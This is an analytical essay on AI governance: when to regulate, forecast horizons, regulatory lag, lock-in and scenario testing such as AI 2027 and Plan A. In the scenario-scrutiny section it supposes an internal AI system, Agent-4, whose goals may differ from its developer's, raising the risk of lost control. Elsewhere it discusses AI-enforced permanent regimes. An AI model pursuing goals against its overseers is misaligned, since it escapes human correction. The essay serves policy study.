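The Act is also a good example of a rule that stayed in force. Congress has neither repealed it nor extended it to computers, and lawyers were still arguing in *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies v. Denso* (2020) about whether it covered hard drives built into cars. The court held that it did not. But a law that nobody bothers to repeal because it no longer does much is a fairly minor mistake. To show that early AI rules would do lasting damage, Winter and Bullock would need examples of laws that stayed in force and kept causing harm.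 Their brief discussion of nuclear power is more relevant, because they think overregulation there has probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented.

### The predictions that remain

Winter and Bullock concede that radical optionality needs some long-range forecasts, starting with the possible arrival of transformative AI within ten years. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) allows about 15 years. This forecast is undemanding because it only has to be right about whether transformative AI could arrive in that time, not about the date. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly concludes that public governance cannot depend on a single forecast of progress through 2030. If progress stalled, taxpayers would have paid for mostly unneeded capacity, but companies would have lost little.

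The assumption that oversight will "inevitably" be necessary is bolder. Winter and Bullock defend it by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which nobody thinks private individuals should be free to buy. The comparison is persuasive if AI turns out to be as important militarily as nuclear weapons, which is a prediction.

The strategy also relies on predictions that Winter and Bullock discuss less. One is that tests and reports will reveal a danger early enough for a government to respond. This prediction could be wrong if AI greatly sped up AI research. Another is that the capacity governments build now will suit the problem they eventually face. A system that collects reports from five companies works while those five build all the most capable models, but it would miss a dangerous model from a sixth. General technical expertise is safer in this respect than a detailed reporting scheme, because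 officials can apply it to problems that nobody had in mind when they were hired.

### Between permissionless innovation and precaution

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is the best-known advocate of permissionless innovation, the view that people should be free to try new technologies without first getting permission, and that governments should deal with any harms through existing law and voluntary standards. The best argument for this view is that the benefits lost by forbidding experiments are hard to see. People injured by a product can complain, but nobody knows who would have benefited from a product that a regulator kept off the market. A legislature that hears mainly about injuries will therefore tend to forbid too much.

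*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that courts applying general law case by case can adapt to new technology better than legislatures writing special statutes, and that such statutes also expose an industry to biased enforcement and regulatory capture. The history of home taping partly supports this. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that recording a television broadcast at home to watch later was fair use. Fifteen years later, O'Scannlain drew on that decision when he compared moving music onto an MP3 player with recording a programme. The statute Congress had written specifically for digital copying did not apply. But by Rosenblatt and Singer's count, tape had been a mass-market music technology for 18 years before the 1984 decision settled the law. Winter and Bullock object to permissionless innovation because the public, unlike the music industry, might not survive a similar wait over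 a technology with the destructive power of nuclear weapons.

Thierer also calls for a pause on new rules in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. In June 2025, Congress considered a bill with a similar provision, which at first would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed the provision because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or to replace the state laws with federal ones. Bans on regulation, like regulation itself, can be hard to reverse, so people who worry about path dependence have reason to be wary of both.

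The precautionary principle supports regulating sooner. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stricter versions would forbid an activity until its promoters had shown it to be safe, which for AI might mean requiring a licence for every advanced model. The best argument for precaution is that permitting a dangerous technology can be worse than delaying a safe one. If a government delays a safe technology for ten years, its benefits arrive late and some people die who could have been saved, but if it permits a technology that kills everyone, no one can correct the mistake.

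Winter and Bullock accept this reasoning in theory but reply that authoritarian states would probably continue the research if democracies stopped, and that advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. The first reply is a good objection to a ban in one country but a weaker one to an international agreement, which they dismiss mainly as unrealistic. They also prefer to start from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record should carry little weight in judging the risk of extinction, because no one would have survived to observe a technology that caused it.

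In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) raise a more practical objection, warning that Europe risks regulating without the expertise to enforce its rules. A licensing office with nobody able to assess applications could only approve them all, refuse them all or take the developer's word. Precautionary regulation therefore requires most of the same government capacity, and at an earlier stage.

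### Whether to wait for evidence

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

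Ball's position is typical of those who would wait to regulate. In 2024, Ball suspected that AI models would soon create new biological and cybersecurity risks, but opposed SB 1047 because the timing and nature of the threat were too uncertain. Ball would act on such a guess in personal decisions, but wants much more confidence before recommending a policy that could burden millions of people. An article in Lawfare likewise treats premature regulation as more damaging than continued study.

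Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to this kind of argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that policy should use evidence, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. There is little evidence of a new kind of harm until it happens. Companies also influence which evidence exists, because they decide much of what researchers can study and what the public sees. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

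Casper and colleagues argue that regulation should first aim to produce evidence. They propose 15 regulatory goals, including government AI institutes, model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Much of this matches Winter and Bullock's list, although Casper and colleagues worry mainly about industry delay, and Winter and Bullock about premature rules. They can agree because a duty to report does little harm if the danger turns out not to be real, so a government can justify it on much weaker evidence than a duty to withdraw a product.

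Even with better reporting, experts would sometimes interpret the same results differently, as they did with some of METR's evidence about Anthropic. A government must then decide who bears the burden of proof. Winter and Bullock's optimism about new technology would favour letting the developer proceed, but the history of tobacco is a reason to make the developer prove its case.

### Whether the government would ever act

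Radical optionality is convenient for AI companies, which would avoid heavy rules now while taxpayers paid for most of the preparation. Bullock discussed this concern on the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future* podcast. Bullock argues in an article that companies and the public would both gain from a competent government, because a sudden public demand for regulation could otherwise produce clumsy rules. That may well be true, and a policy is not wrong because companies like it. The more serious problem is that companies could get the delay without the public getting the capacity, because a legislature can hold off regulation by doing nothing but has to vote for money and staff.

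One protection is to put both parts of the policy into the same law. For example, Winter and Bullock suggest that Congress could override state rules in the same bill that creates federal transparency requirements.

Political will is already weak. Almost everyone in the US debate claims to favour more testing of AI models, including the leading companies and the Trump administration. Yet CAISI remains small, and Winter and Bullock report that a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal for a federal evaluation programme had no serious chance of passing. They argue that their policies are at least more realistic than a treaty banning advanced AI, and that supporters of stricter measures should back these policies in the meantime. This is a fair reply to people who want a treaty, but it gives no reason to expect Congress to fund the programme on the scale Winter and Bullock want.

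Capacity can also decay. Experts leave for better-paid jobs, and knowledge of last year's models loses value quickly. Officials abandoned the Biden administration's reporting proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Establishing an agency by statute makes it harder to abolish, but a government can still neglect it. A better reply is that most of this capacity would be in regular use, so staff would keep their skills current by testing each new model and reading each company's reports.

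Some critics fear that governments would use the capacity too readily. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting duties and whistleblower protections give officials little power to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. In *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, supports all of their recommendations but doubts this reply. He notes that a motivated government can turn a modest power into a far more forceful one than its drafters intended.

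The largest gap in the proposal is that it doesn't specify when to stop waiting. Winter and Bullock would regulate if it became clear that an intolerable risk required rules, but they give no test for "clear" or "intolerable". Bullock concedes that people will disagree about when that moment has come. For some harms, it may never come. A reader of AI Frontiers, which published Bullock's article, gave the example of an automated system that ranks one applicant's résumé 47th instead of 12th and prices another person's loan 0.4% too high. Nobody would sue over either decision, and the government might never notice the combined harm from many of them.

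For more visible dangers, a government could announce in advance what would lead it to change its position. Ball did this as an individual while opposing SB 1047. Ball said models were not yet good enough at reflecting on their work and catching their own mistakes to justify the bill, and promised to reconsider if that changed. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and within weeks Ball decided the condition had been met. Ball later supported SB 53, California's narrower successor to the vetoed bill, which became law a year after o1's release.

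## The case that some decisions need long-range forecasts

A year's wait is tolerable for a law like SB 53, because developers can disclose information without much preparation. Other measures take far longer to prepare, and a government that relied on revision might start them too late. People who want long-range forecasts also worry that AI could speed up its own development, that power or values could become locked in, and that early rules create interests that later block revision. These four arguments are independent, and they do not all require the same kind of forecast.

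### Measures that take years to prepare

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very powerful AI, neither would take the other's word that it was complying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore makes verification a key part of such a deal. The agreement would cap the computation used in training and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Inspectors would first have to find the chips and install monitoring equipment in data centres, and much of that equipment does not exist yet.

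The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, ran into this problem in its own plans. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) describes drafting a story in which the two countries paused AI development before either had an AI that could outdo human programmers. The group then noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology that did not exist, so it added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story and changed its advice to governments accordingly.

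Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the finished scenario, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the equipment would take one to two years to get ready. A short-range forecast covers that, but governments need to look further ahead because other slow steps follow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligent AI might not speed this up much. Officials also need time to learn the subject. If the equipment takes two years, negotiation another two and installation one more (the last two figures are invented), a government has to begin five years before it needs the agreement. It could save time by negotiating while the engineers work, though neither side will want to sign before it knows the equipment can catch cheating.

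The forecast need not be very good, because starting work on verification is fairly cheap. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A government might reasonably pay that even if it saw only a 10% chance of needing the agreement. But it also has to guess what there will be to verify. Monitoring large data centres works only while dangerous AI needs them, and Alexander accepts that a deal between mutually suspicious countries becomes impossible once a university's computers are enough.

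### AI research that speeds itself up

MacAskill and Moorhouse are mainly concerned with speed. They estimated in 2025 that running an AI of a given ability was getting about ten times cheaper each year, while the computing power available for running AI grew about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally capable systems every year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Once AI can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely within two decades, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

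Adding researchers brings diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries go first and people working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years, or nearly double every year, to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments are slow and laboratory equipment is scarce. In their conservative case, where training runs have stopped growing, AI research effort grows about fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which is far more than required. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

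Progress could be faster still if AI improved its own software. Each round of improvement would arrive sooner than the last as long as doubling research effort more than doubled software performance. If performance less than doubled, the process would slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even, and expect any such loop to level off eventually.

The weakest number here is the allowance for experiments, which is little more than a guess. If some experiments take a year, a million extra AI researchers could design better ones but could not make them run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average rate of progress does not depend on the slowest fields, and that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly while drug trials stayed slow. This seems right, and it means the argument is stronger for some rules than for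 others. Rules about AI itself or about cyberweapons would be the first to fall behind. Rules about medical AI might keep up for much longer, especially if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow diffusion.

Where the acceleration did happen, ordinary reviews would be far too slow. At ten times the usual speed, a review held every two years would have to cover twenty years' worth of change at today's pace. During the FRONTIER Act's 180-day wait before a new compute threshold takes effect, there would be about five years' worth. The agency would have to hold a review every ten weeks to keep the amount of change between reviews the same as it is now.

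Human decision-making would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years compressed into ten, so that the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. In this scenario, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

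Governments could use AI to revise their rules faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait for this help. Nanotechnology is one example, since it will probably arrive late in the process. Waiting fails if the problem arrives before the AI that could solve it, if the chance to act has passed by the time that AI arrives, or if officials cannot use it. In 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in Britain and the United States could not easily use the best models available to the public.

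MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. This sign would be a policy trigger and would have the same weaknesses as other triggers. Legislators could write one without knowing when the explosion would start, but only if they took the possibility seriously beforehand.

### Power and values that become permanent

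Collingridge worried that controlling an established technology would be expensive and slow. With AI, correction might become impossible, because AI could remove what usually ends a regime. Even a dictator currently depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an automated army and police force, built to obey one leader, would remove that check. Human supporters also lose their convictions, but a regime could preserve the values of its AI systems by copying them exactly. Two countries might even have AI systems enforce a treaty forever, even if both came to regret it.

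Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how long such arrangements could last in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Digital error correction would let an institution store a detailed description of its goals without losing any of it. AI systems could then check one another against the description and replace any that had drifted. If the institution were also strong enough to defeat every rival, it might survive for millions of years or much longer. They argue that this would be technically feasible, but do not show that anybody will do it.

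Holden Karnofsky earlier called lock-in a weak point in his own case for the importance of this century, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it (*Weak point in "most important century"*, Cold Takes). *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap, but its conclusions still rest on reasoning about institutions that nobody has seen. Policymakers can ignore most of the dispute over whether lock-in could last millions of years, because a government that nobody could remove for thirty years would defeat any plan to correct mistakes at the next review.

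Some decisions about military AI might have to be made early. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if a US president orders it to act in a way that may conflict with the Constitution. Congress could require military systems to refuse clearly unlawful orders before the armed forces depend on them. If Congress waited until a president had misused such systems, that president might be able to stop it from acting.

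Some agreements also have to be made before the outcome is known. Neither the United States nor China knows which of them will lead in superintelligent AI. Each might therefore promise to share the benefits if it wins, since most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of an enormous gain to a 20% chance of all of it. Once the winner is known, it has no reason to sign, so waiting for more information, which normally helps policymakers, would rule out the deal. The agreement would also be hard to enforce, because the winner would have no reason to keep its promise either. Both countries would need some way to bind themselves, which again depends on the slow work on verification.

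### Rules that create their own defenders

Less dramatic rules can also be hard to undo. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes in *The closing window for AI governance* that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. It fears that the Act was premature and could commit institutions to a path that does not suit how AI develops.

People who arrange their affairs around a rule gain an interest in keeping it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post, is an early rule that still shapes the internet. Companies built large businesses on that protection, so they have good reason to defend it. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could become a similar interest group. If they hired staff and bought equipment for one kind of audit, they would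 probably oppose a change that made those audits unnecessary, even if it made AI safer.

International rules can last even longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and note that the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Negotiators who considered only the next two years would have little reason to discuss who may own material from asteroids. If AI then caused rapid industrial growth in space, countries would start with whatever rules the negotiators had left.

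A legislature that takes this seriously has to predict who will gain from a rule and how hard they will fight to keep it. This political forecast may be easier than one about AI, because the likely beneficiaries are often lobbying while the legislature drafts the bill.

### Running a policy through a detailed future

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI that ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. According to 80,000 Hours, millions of people read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. The follow-up, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

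Between the two, the group proposed "scenario scrutiny" as a test for other people's policies. The person proposing a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether every company and government has already done what best serves its interests. The test is only a minimum requirement, and a policy fails it if nobody can write such a story without making someone in it behave implausibly.

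Scenario scrutiny, like robust decision making, is a way to find futures in which a policy fails, but analysts examine one future in detail instead of simulating many. They can therefore find problems that nobody thought to put in a model, such as a rival government with a strong motive to cheat.

AI Futures Project uses the world of *AI 2027* to test a law that makes AI developers strictly liable, meaning that they pay for harm even if they were not careless. In this test, Congress passes the law in 2026. By 2027, the leading US company is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold, but does not know whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind.

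The liability law may already have stopped some risky public releases. Agent-4, however, works inside the company, so there are no customers to injure. If the company shuts Agent-4 down, it loses its lead. If the company keeps running it, it may lose control of the system, but the only legal penalty is damages that a court would award later. By then the harm might be too large for any company to pay for, or there might be no functioning court. A sensible executive would worry much more about the Chinese competitor than about the lawsuit, and the law does nothing about that race.

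In another future, a criminal uses a publicly available model to break into hospital computers. The victims survive, the courts still work, and the developer can pay damages. Strict liability would then give the developer a good reason to install better safeguards before release. The exercise therefore shows that someone who is mainly worried about a race to build uncontrollable AI needs to propose something in addition to liability, which may still be a good policy.

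The liability law would have the same weakness in 2035, or with different companies, so a government can use the scenario as a test without believing that Agent-4 will exist in 2027. But fixing every weakness would be too expensive, and to choose which to fix first, the government has to judge how likely each scenario is. Using a scenario as a test can therefore postpone the argument about forecasts but cannot avoid it.

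Readers who use a scenario for testing can easily start to believe it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says vague statements are more likely to be true, but working out the details is valuable even if the story is unlikely. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of happening as written. Yet people tend to judge an event more likely once they can imagine it easily, and AI Futures Project admits that writing a scenario may make its authors overconfident. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners are more likely to anchor on an initial estimate if they use only one scenario. The obvious remedy is to write several scenarios with different assumptions about who behaves badly.

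Plan A shows another way to misuse the method. It has the US government make only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects that a stress test cannot simply assume the political change on which the policy depends. The objection is fair if Plan A is meant as a test, but the plan is still useful as a description of what a willing government could do, and it is candid about the odds. Friedman reports that its authors' individual estimates of the chance that it happens range from 3% to 15%, and that they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

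### Whether poor forecasts can justify early action

The simplest reply to these arguments is that nobody can see far enough ahead. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither expertise in the field nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions about AI, and therefore recommends planning with scenarios. A later section covers the accuracy of long-range AI forecasts, but the AI Futures Project's revisions suggest how unstable they are. The group, which tries to update its forecasts every quarter, forecasts among other things when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after the previous forecast.

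A government that had scheduled its policies around late 2029 would have had to redo the schedule. But suppose that in early 2026 it was considering a five-year programme to prepare for an international agreement, and wanted to finish by the forecast date. It was already too late to do so on either forecast, so the revision would not have changed the decision to start. A forecast that moved the date to 2045 would have changed it. The argument from long preparation times therefore still holds against the reply for measures that are cheap and would be useful across a wide range of dates, such as developing monitoring equipment. Ordering every data centre in the country to install the equipment immediately would require much more confidence.

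A reply that is harder to answer is that acting on a wrong forecast can cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, and Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". If dangerous AI turned out to be decades away, the two governments would have gained great power over the world's computing for little benefit, and they might be unwilling to give it up. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves list stronger global government as one way values could become permanent.

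Plan A includes a way to reverse the growth in computing power. The United States would build new data centres in places like Mongolia, and China in places like Canada, so that if the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's new computing capacity without starting a world war. Destroying the data centres would not dissolve the inspectorate or return control over chips to companies and smaller countries.

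It is hard to say how permanent such an agreement would be. The space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years, but Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons, stopped working in 2023 and expired in 2026. Governments seem to abandon agreements fairly readily when the agreements keep them from something they badly want to do. An agreement that gave its two main members control over everybody else might last longer.

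The lock-in argument is strongest for limits on power that would make sense even if the forecast were wrong. For example, a rule that military AI must refuse clearly unlawful orders would do little harm if armies automated slowly. The argument is much weaker as a reason to create a powerful new authority, because that authority could also become permanent.

The argument about an intelligence explosion holds in a limited form. A two-year review would be useless during an explosion, even if nobody can say when one would happen or thinks it probable. That is enough to justify giving officials emergency powers in advance, or agreeing on ways to slow development. It does not justify detailed rules for the world afterwards, because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse admit, most of the technologies involved may be ones that nobody has imagined.

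The argument about vested interests does not justify relying on long-range forecasts. Companies will defend a mistaken rule that they profit from whether the legislature based it on a forecast for 2040 or on last year's accidents, and the Centre for Future Generations is complaining about a law that regulated early. The argument is more useful as advice on drafting. A legislature that expects to revise a rule should avoid giving people a financial reason to keep it unchanged, for instance by giving verifiers short licences that cover more than one kind of audit.

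## How far ahead a rule-maker must see, given how slowly rules change

Even a rule that nobody defends takes time to replace, and it stays in force during this response lag. Officials who settle on a revision today are therefore choosing a rule for the world as it will be when the revision takes effect. A short-horizon forecast is enough only if it reaches at least as far ahead as the response lag and someone can repair any harm that a danger it missed does during the lag.

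Scheduled reviews make the first condition stricter, because a revised rule has to last until the next revision replaces it. If a revision takes one year and reviews are two years apart, officials at each review are choosing a rule for a period that starts one year ahead and ends three years ahead, and they have to forecast to the end of it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an agency could review the compute threshold every two years, the minimum the bill requires. If it took a year over each rule-making, which is an assumption, and then waited the required 180 days, it would be choosing a threshold for 18 to 42 months ahead. That period ends well past the two years a short-horizon forecast covers. An agency that can start a review whenever it notices a problem avoids the extra two years.

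### How long a revision takes

Detection is the easiest of the four parts of the response lag to overlook, because a dispute about rules usually starts after somebody has noticed the problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. It published the review in November, almost four months after 15 July, even though it had seen a private version of the company's report.

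Deciding on a change is usually the longest part, and amending an old statute can take far longer than the roughly three years the EU spent on its AI Act. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of a ban on asbestos products under the Act's demanding requirements. That ruling made the law's weakness plain, but Congress did not overhaul it until 2016.

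Delegating technical matters to agencies is faster, but agencies still usually take years to issue a rule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. Private standards bodies are no quicker than a fast agency. The International Organization for Standardization says its standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication.

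Regulators can issue emergency orders within days. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after a crash in Ethiopia killed 157 people. However, another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia more than four months earlier. The agency had responded to that crash within nine days, but only by telling pilots how to handle the fault. It was slow to recognise how serious the problem was. It was also slow to replace the emergency order with a lasting solution, taking another 20 months to approve a corrected design.

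Implementation adds notice periods, such as the FRONTIER Act's 180 days, and the rule then takes more time to have its full effect. A stricter emission standard for new cars does little at first because the average car on American roads is more than twelve years old. A rule for new AI models likewise leaves existing ones in use. A lag of one to four years is therefore realistic for anything short of an emergency order, and a statute may take longer.

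### What can change during the lag

If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a lag of L months. In March 2025, METR estimated that the METR time horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The last column below shows how far off officials would be if they planned on the older figure when the newer one was true.

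| Lag | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Officials' forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 11 times | 9 times |
| 5 years | 100,000 times | 380 times | 270 times |

An error in the estimated doubling time compounds, so one that is tolerable in a six-month forecast becomes too large to tolerate in a five-year one. This is the main mathematical reason to prefer short, frequently updated forecasts. A forecaster who checks the trend every six months starts again from the true level each time, so the error has only six months to compound.

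The five-year row shouldn't be taken as a prediction. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate. 100,000 times that is more than a thousand years of full-time work, and nobody knows what it would mean for a model to have such a horizon or how to test for it.

Exponential growth also means that a government with a long lag has to act on very early signs. Planners on the Thames can decide when the water is a fixed distance below the danger level, because they expect the sea to rise by a roughly steady amount each year. If an indicator doubles every d months and the lag is L months, officials have to decide once the indicator reaches the danger level divided by 2^(L/d). At the current rate, that is a tenth of the danger level for a one-year lag and a hundredth for a two-year lag. Few legislators will vote for a burdensome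 rule when the indicator is at a hundredth of the danger level.

Suppose that models become dangerous once their METR time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, reaches 200 hours (an invented figure). Starting from 27 hours, it would reach 200 in about 10 months if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in about 20 months if it doubled every 7. An agency that needed 18 months to make a rule would be eight months late in the first case and two months early in the second.

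Choosing the right doubling time is hard even with good data. When METR revised its task set in early 2026, it got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These imply growth of between 2 and 4 times over six months, but between 13 and about 300 times over two years. Even short forecasts can be wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra found that a January forecast for the end of the year looked too low by March.

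Errors in estimates of current time horizons matter less than errors in their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human timings could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current growth rate, an error of that size changes the date on which a model reaches any given horizon by a little over four months. This difference does not grow over time, so officials can allow for it by starting that much sooner.

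The METR time horizon measures capability, so none of these figures estimates harm. A model with ten times the horizon might do no extra damage if criminals cannot get it, or far more than ten times the damage if it can complete the last step of an attack that earlier models could not finish. The horizon also varies by type of task. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a computer screen, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. Officials can use the arithmetic to estimate how out of date their picture of AI's software skills will be when a new rule takes effect.

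### When the distant future makes no difference

Sometimes a planner can prove that nothing in the distant future would change today's best decision. Harvey Wagner and Thomson Whitin published the classic result of this kind in 1958. It concerns a factory whose owner knows how many units customers will want each month. Every production run has a fixed cost, so the owner would like to make several months' supply at once, but storing units costs money.

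Suppose that a production run costs $100, that storing a unit for a month costs $1, and that customers want 50 units in January, 60 in February and 120 in March. The owner should make February's units in January, because storing them costs $60 and another run would cost $100. The owner should start a new run in March, because storing March's units for even one month would cost $120. Wagner and Whitin proved that demand from April onward, whatever it is, gives the owner no reason to change the plan for January and February.

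The proof works because March is a fresh start. The owner can begin another run at the usual price, and nothing the factory did in January limits what it can do later. Some AI rules are fairly similar. An agency that asks developers to fill in a yearly report can change the questions next year, so it does not need to know what models will be like in 2032. A licensing system that creates an industry of verifiers does not allow a fresh start. Delay also matters, because if the factory needed two months to make a unit, its owner would have to know demand two months further ahead.

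In 1988, Christian Bes and Suresh Sethi studied when a planner who looks only a limited distance ahead can be sure of the first decision. Their general treatment covers planners who are uncertain about the future. Discounting, or giving less weight to later costs, helps. Suppose a planner gives each year's costs a fraction β of the weight of the previous year's, and no year can cost more than M. Everything after year T then adds at most β^T × M/(1 − β) to the total. If one option beats the others by more than this amount over the first T years, no later event can reverse the choice.

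This is reassuring when the stakes are modest, but M is the worst that can happen in a year, and for some AI decisions that is a catastrophe. At a discount rate of 5%, the planner must look about 47 years further ahead for each tenfold increase in M, if the gap between the options stays the same. Someone who thinks future deaths matter as much as present ones should not discount them, and without discounting this guarantee disappears.

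### Why faster revision can overshoot

Frequent revisions to a rule do not help much if officials cannot yet see what the last one did. Similarly, a person in a shower with slow pipes turns the tap towards hot and feels no change. They take the delay as evidence that the first turn did not work, so they turn the tap further and get scalded a few seconds later.

In control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, delay limits how strongly a controller can correct without overshooting. The simplest model is dx/dt = −k × x(t − τ), where x is the distance from the target, k is how strongly the controller corrects what it measures, and τ is the delay. If kτ is below about 0.37, the system settles without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it swings back and forth before settling, and above 1.57 the swings grow. With a two-year delay, a regulator can correct the observed gap at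 a rate of up to 18% a year without overshooting, but at more than 79% a year the swings keep growing.

An agency could easily overcorrect when its rules are slow to take effect. Suppose it tightens a rule because too many developers are releasing dangerous models, and the change takes two years to work. At its review a year later, the agency sees no improvement and tightens the rule again. Once both changes take effect, developers may face a far stricter rule than anybody intended. The public might then demand an equally hasty relaxation.

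People handle such delays badly even in simple settings. In 1989 John Sterman reported on a management game in which players order beer that takes weeks to arrive. Players largely ignored the beer they had ordered but not yet received, and the average team's costs were about ten times what they would have been under a good ordering rule.

Regulators could avoid overshooting by making small corrections, but a regulator who closes 18% of the gap between the rule and the technology each year will never catch up if that gap widens tenfold a year. In 1957, the engineer Otto Smith proposed a better solution, using a model to predict the effects of adjustments already made and correcting only what remains. A rule-maker who does this must forecast to the end of the response lag, including how companies will respond to rules that are not yet in force, and the alternative is to shorten the lag.

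### Whether the doubling time will hold

The arithmetic so far assumes that the doubling time stays constant during the lag. If it halved, a government with a one-year lag would face 100-fold growth instead of tenfold, the same as if its lag had doubled. AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time in this way, and METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside investigation of whether this has begun to happen.

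According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 people and examining data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

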